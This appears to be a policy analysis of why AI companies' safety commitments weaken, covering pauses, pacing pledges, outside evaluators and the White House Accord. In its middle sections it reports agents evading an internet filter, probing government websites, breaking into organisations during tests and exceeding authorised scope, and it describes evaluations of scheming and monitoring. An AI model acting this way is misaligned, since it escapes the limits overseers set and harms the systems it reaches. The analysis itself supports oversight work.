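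The delay also gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems before the new deadline. A system already on the market before that date generally falls under the law only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same tool launched a month later. The company may soon lose this advantage if it has to update the tool substantially to keep its customers.

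According to Legal 500, the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or persuade lawmakers to pass another delay.

### Did the promise still fit?

Promises should fail differently depending on whether speed or competition is the cause. If technology is changing too fast, promises should fail because they no longer fit it, as when a test stops working or a rule no longer protects anyone. A company that still wanted the protection would then replace the old rule with one about as strict. If competition is the cause, companies should drop promises that still fit because keeping them has become too great a disadvantage. The replacements should then be weaker or depend on what rivals do.

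xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on lying only a week after publishing that limit, which can hardly have become obsolete so quickly. The company's defence was that the limit didn't cover coding models.

OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to the superalignment effort was also unlikely to become outdated as models improved, because it was a share of existing computing power. Insiders said the team got far less. Google's ban on AI weapons arguably became more relevant as AI improved, but Google withdrew it, citing global competition.

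Both explanations fit Anthropic's promise to pause. The pacing problem can explain why Anthropic struggled to measure certain thresholds, but competition better explains why its remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals do.

A defender of the pacing explanation could reply that the promise had become unrealistic, since Karnofsky thought keeping it might mean pausing for years. But such a pause would threaten the company much less if its rivals had to pause too.

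Revisions across the industry give mixed evidence for this explanation. Updating rules for new technology should strengthen some and weaken others, but Zhu traced changes to existing commitments and found that most weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, which suggests that companies were doing more than keeping up with the technology. However, companies also added new commitments, and some early promises may have been too ambitious.

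The next table sorts a wider set of cases by the speed of the technology and the strength of rivalry. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Technology | Rivalry | Did the promise still fit? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN torture convention | Slow | Weak | Yes | Members' records were barely better than other countries' |
| Responsible Care, on pollution | Slow | Moderate | Yes | It brought no clear improvement |
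| Bangladesh Accord | Slow | Strong | Yes | Factories fixed about 90% of identified defects by the end of 2018 |
| Submarine rules of 1936 | Moderate | Very strong | Yes, though at a high military cost | The major naval powers abandoned them in war |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Fast | Moderate | Yes, but standards were missing | The EU delayed them |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI | Fast | Strong | Mostly | They took effect in August 2025 |
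| OpenAI's 20% promise | Fast | Strong | Yes | The team received much less, according to insiders |
| Anthropic's pause promise | Fast | Strong | Partly | Anthropic replaced it with conditional promises |
| Anthropic's two military limits | Fast | Strong | Yes | Anthropic kept them |

Promises and practice can diverge without fast-changing technology, as they did under the torture convention and Responsible Care. Strong rivalry isn't necessary either, because a government can torture prisoners without competing with anyone. Both cases had weak enforcement, which the technology and rivalry explanations leave out. The Accord did better in a fiercely competitive industry, probably in part because unions could take brands to arbitration.

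Speed and rivalry together don't make failure certain either, as Anthropic's two military limits show. But the table can't separate their effects on AI promises, because none of the cases combines fast technology with weak rivalry. An AI developer with no competitors would be the best test. If it also kept dropping its promises as its models improved, speed would look much more important.

### When institutions move quickly

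Companies can change their own rules far faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement within days of announcing it. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy in about four and a half months between February and July 2026, a period in which task length might double once. A company that finds a safety rule outdated can therefore replace it before the technology has moved much further.

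Finding the right rule can take longer than publishing it. Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 more than a year before it took effect, and revising the policy faster would not have made the biology trial finish sooner. Quick revisions therefore weaken the claim that companies are stuck with obsolete rules, but the evidence needed to write better ones could still arrive too late.

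Governments can also act within days. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5, without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night rather than try to separate users by nationality.

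National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick relied on existing powers over civilian technology that a foreign military might use for intelligence, so he didn't need a new AI law. Laws passed before a model existed can therefore give a government power over it, if officials are willing to use them.

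Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, in which a user asks the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

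The restrictions lasted 18 days. The administration lifted them on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The episode is good evidence that governments can sometimes act fast enough to stop a model, but much weaker evidence that they can regulate AI well at that speed. Officials gave no public reason at the time, and the order applied to a company already in court against the administration. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, warned that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". An official with broad powers can act in days, but it takes longer to establish whether a jailbreak is dangerous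 and to apply the same standard to every developer.

The EU has also shown that it can change course fairly quickly. The AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to law in force. The Omnibus took about eight months, from November 2025 to 27 July 2026, and took effect six days before the original high-risk deadline. The comparison isn't equal, because an amendment is easier to write than a new law. Still, lawmakers managed to delay one set of duties and add a new ban in that time, which suggests that political agreement affects an institution's speed as much as its procedures do.

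### Rivalry and speed

Speed and competition aren't fully separate causes, because competition helps determine how fast AI develops. Models improve when companies buy chips, hire researchers and run training, and each company decides how much to spend partly by watching the others. Gan's model illustrates this mechanism but doesn't measure it. In the model, racing labs get through a dangerous stage of development almost four times as fast as labs under a common limit on computing power.

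Companies can also slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. If they all slowed down together, some progress would continue, since chipmakers and university researchers would keep working. But the companies control enough of the pace that it isn't simply an outside force that makes their promises impossible to keep.

Competition can also slow institutions down. A government that fears losing its AI industry has a reason to postpone costly rules, and companies worried about their competitors have a reason to lobby for the delay. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models after Mistral emerged as a French contender. Where this happens, competition widens the gap by both speeding up the technology and delaying the law.

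Speed in turn makes a pause more expensive, though mainly when rivals keep going. Suppose two companies start level and one pauses for t months while the other's capability doubles every d months. The company that paused ends up behind by a factor of

2^(t/d)

After one company pauses for six months, its rival is 1.4 times as capable as the paused company if capability doubles every year, and 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every four months. If both companies pause, they remain level at either speed. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the paused company might catch up by copying its rival, so it probably overstates the lasting damage.

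Faster progress also gives a leading company less time to work on safety before its rivals catch up. A lead of one doubling lasts a year at the slower speed but only four months at the faster one. Anthropic has promised to delay while it has a significant lead, so faster progress by rivals could end that promise sooner.

Rapid technical progress also makes it easier to justify going ahead. When tests quickly stop being informative and careful studies take months, a company often can't show whether a new model is safe or dangerous. A company without rivals could wait for the answer, but one that is falling behind has a reason to read uncertain results favourably. OpenAI arguably did this when it relied on proxy tests to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

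The speed of AI progress alone explains fairly well why tests stop being useful and evidence arrives late, and it may explain why some early thresholds needed rewriting. It doesn't explain why companies made their rules depend on competitors, or why promises that still made sense failed. Competition better explains most of those failures, and speed strengthens its effect because companies that wait fall further behind. We don't know which effect is larger, or by how much, because nobody has observed frontier AI advancing this quickly without a race.

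How to make commitments last depends on whether they fail mainly because institutions are slow or because competition is strong. If slow institutions were the main problem, governments could solve much of it by hiring more experts, finishing standards earlier and giving regulators power to update rules. But under strong competition, a government could use that power to weaken its rules sooner.

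## Restraint that was kept, made mutual or opened to inspection

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work without waiting for rivals to do the same. Their chief executives then called for the whole industry to slow down, and both companies agreed to let in outside evaluators.

### Stopping alone

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What followed |
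|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Astra's rollout began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI shelved its next release |
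| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | No fixed period | Astra remained OpenAI's flagship |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |

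OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*. The paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

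Despite the drawbacks OpenAI described, the companies could probably bear the pauses. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stops all work for two weeks falls about 8% behind a rival that keeps going. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably fell behind by less. Anthropic's pause was also partial. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

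Incidents explain the pauses better than earlier promises do. OpenAI's framework may have contributed, since the company could not rule out a "critical" rating for Astra in early August. But the attack came first, and OpenAI tightened its controls in response to both the attack and the possible rating. Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause, and its remaining promises to delay did not cover a test that went wrong.

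The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a standard working as intended, because OpenAI tested the model, found that it fell short and held it back. But another accident would have been more embarrassing after two months of incidents. OpenAI was also already selling Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

### A pledge that waits for rivals

In all four cases the company decided alone when to stop and when to restart. A threshold pledge takes effect only when enough rivals have joined, so nobody has to slow down alone.

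Suppose five companies are considering a slowdown. A company that slows alone loses $600 million in business, and the loss shrinks by $150 million for each rival that slows too. Each company puts a value of $200 million on the danger it avoids by slowing.

| Companies slowing | Business each one loses | Gain or loss from slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | −$400 million |
| 2 | $450 million | −$250 million |
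| 3 | $300 million | −$100 million |
| 4 | $150 million | +$50 million |
| 5 | $0 | +$200 million |

No company will slow down first, but each can safely sign a pledge to slow down that takes effect only once four companies have signed. When the fourth signs, all four slow down, and each is $50 million better off than if it broke the pledge. The fifth company then has a reason to join too.

With a threshold of three, each signatory would gain $100 million by cheating, so the pledge would probably collapse, while a threshold of five would let any one company block it. The example is also a stag hunt, meaning that each company does best by waiting if the others wait. If racing while the others waited brought in an extra $500 million, each company would want to be the one that stayed out, and the pledge would need penalties as well as a threshold.

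Signatories also have to agree on what counts as slowing down, what triggers it, when it ends and who settles disputes. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, uses tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger and offers four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. The third adds a single auditor who tests several developers' models, and all those developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

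The risk of antitrust scrutiny was one of the pressures on the banks' climate alliance. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the same risk may deter AI companies even from joint safety testing or sharing information.

### What the slowdown proposals leave open

Some developers have come close to offering a threshold pledge. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so. But the statement doesn't specify how many rivals must slow down or who would verify that they had.

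In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The US government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models and OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted the means to enforce a pledge to slow down, but did not commit their employers to one. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

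Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from current models, in his view, and an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

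His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would instead take adequate time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

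Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. With Amodei, that brought the number of leading developers in support to four. If the four had signed a pledge that took effect at four signatures, it would have bound them. But they had only endorsed an essay, so none of them was obliged to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

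In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

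A law would bind companies that refused to join. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's position that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further and companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he calls even the standard that Anthropic is encouraging rivals to match "woefully inadequate", and points out that Anthropic speeds up the race by staying at the front.

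The United States and China also agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called them an AI dialogue. The channel could reduce the danger of misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not show either government how fast the other's developers were training new models.

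| Proposal | What would trigger a slowdown | What would end it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer quoted by Lawfare | An unspecified number of rivals slowing verifiably | Unspecified, beyond "temporarily" | Unspecified |
| Employees' letter | It asks for tools to pace progress, not for a fixed slowdown | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei's September plan | Company and government agreement, with no number of participants | "Adequate time" for safety work | Outside evaluators, for safety practices |
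| Amodei's November outline | A law | The law's terms | Whoever the law empowers |
| US–China dialogue | It provides for talks and incident reports, not a slowdown | Does not apply | No common inspector |

Amodei's plan is the clearest about who would judge whether a promise to slow down is being kept, so it matters that those evaluators are independent. If they can't see the relevant evidence, or can't publish what they find, rivals will have little reason to trust the promise.

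### Evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work.

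Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told its existing evaluators that they controlled their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement with an outside evaluator on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

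Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

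METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised, with exceptions for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work with other developers, but says it generally tries to share such details when they are important enough.

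### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, for what it calls a first phase:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring as well.
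- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after their main training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation. Apollo's terms are the most detailed and differ in several ways from METR's at Anthropic.

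| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Employees can share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves which employees can talk freely |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
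| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |

Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. According to Apollo, OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable.

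In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and the questions they will investigate, but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a weaker promise it signed later that month, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

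Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint to NPR. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

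OpenAI's explanation reasonably defends starting with a pilot, but it doesn't justify describing that pilot as employee-like access, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company's permission. The limits matter most for dangers the evaluators didn't expect, since a casual conversation may reveal a problem outside the agreed claims.

Both companies choose their evaluators and can decide whether to keep working with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of companies' models, which it also needs for its research. Even an independent evaluator may miss a problem, because a model's behaviour in tests is often weak evidence of what it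 will do elsewhere.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published a separate study on 5 November that shows both the value and the limits of inside access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 staff interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain of its broader judgement and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Within that range, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 16 to 36 months at the earlier pace.

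METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but was very uncertain about that figure. In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

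The estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

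Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

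McCandlish's argument is partly persuasive, since publishing a method for speeding up AI could worsen the race. It also means that competition limits verification, because outsiders need the same evidence that rivals want. The study began before the embedded programme, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it doesn't show how the narrower redaction rules will work.

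The study also doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise to slow down. Amodei's September commitment covered evaluators, and the slowdown he proposed was a coordinated one. METR compared a whole year with an earlier period, and only the last seven weeks of its investigation came after his essay, so it couldn't have detected a small change of pace that autumn. The result confirms his claim that progress was accelerating and doesn't indicate that Anthropic had slowed on its own. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving its models.

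METR's finding about Anthropic's public risk report may be more troubling. Anthropic had offered such reports partly to make up for dropping its pause commitment. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could correct this only because Anthropic had let it see the data.

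The finding could also activate Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, and a doubling of AI progress driven partly by automation is now enough to qualify a model. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis. But even if Anthropic agrees with Cotra, the promises also depend on its rivals, and their conditions seem unlikely to be met with OpenAI so close.

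### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions, during both training and use. They also try to prevent models from breaking into other systems.
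- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent board committee receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and the Accord sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI.

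*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". A company that ignored the Accord might face bad publicity or an angry president, and state laws on safety frameworks would still apply.

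The most visible implementation of the Accord so far is Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with outside evaluators. Amodei had committed Anthropic to this before the Accord, and Altman had promised to match him, so neither programme can be credited entirely to the Accord. OpenAI did cite it when announcing its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord calls for an independent assessment of safety controls but doesn't require employee-like access, so OpenAI can plausibly keep its White House promise while falling short of the one Altman made two weeks earlier.
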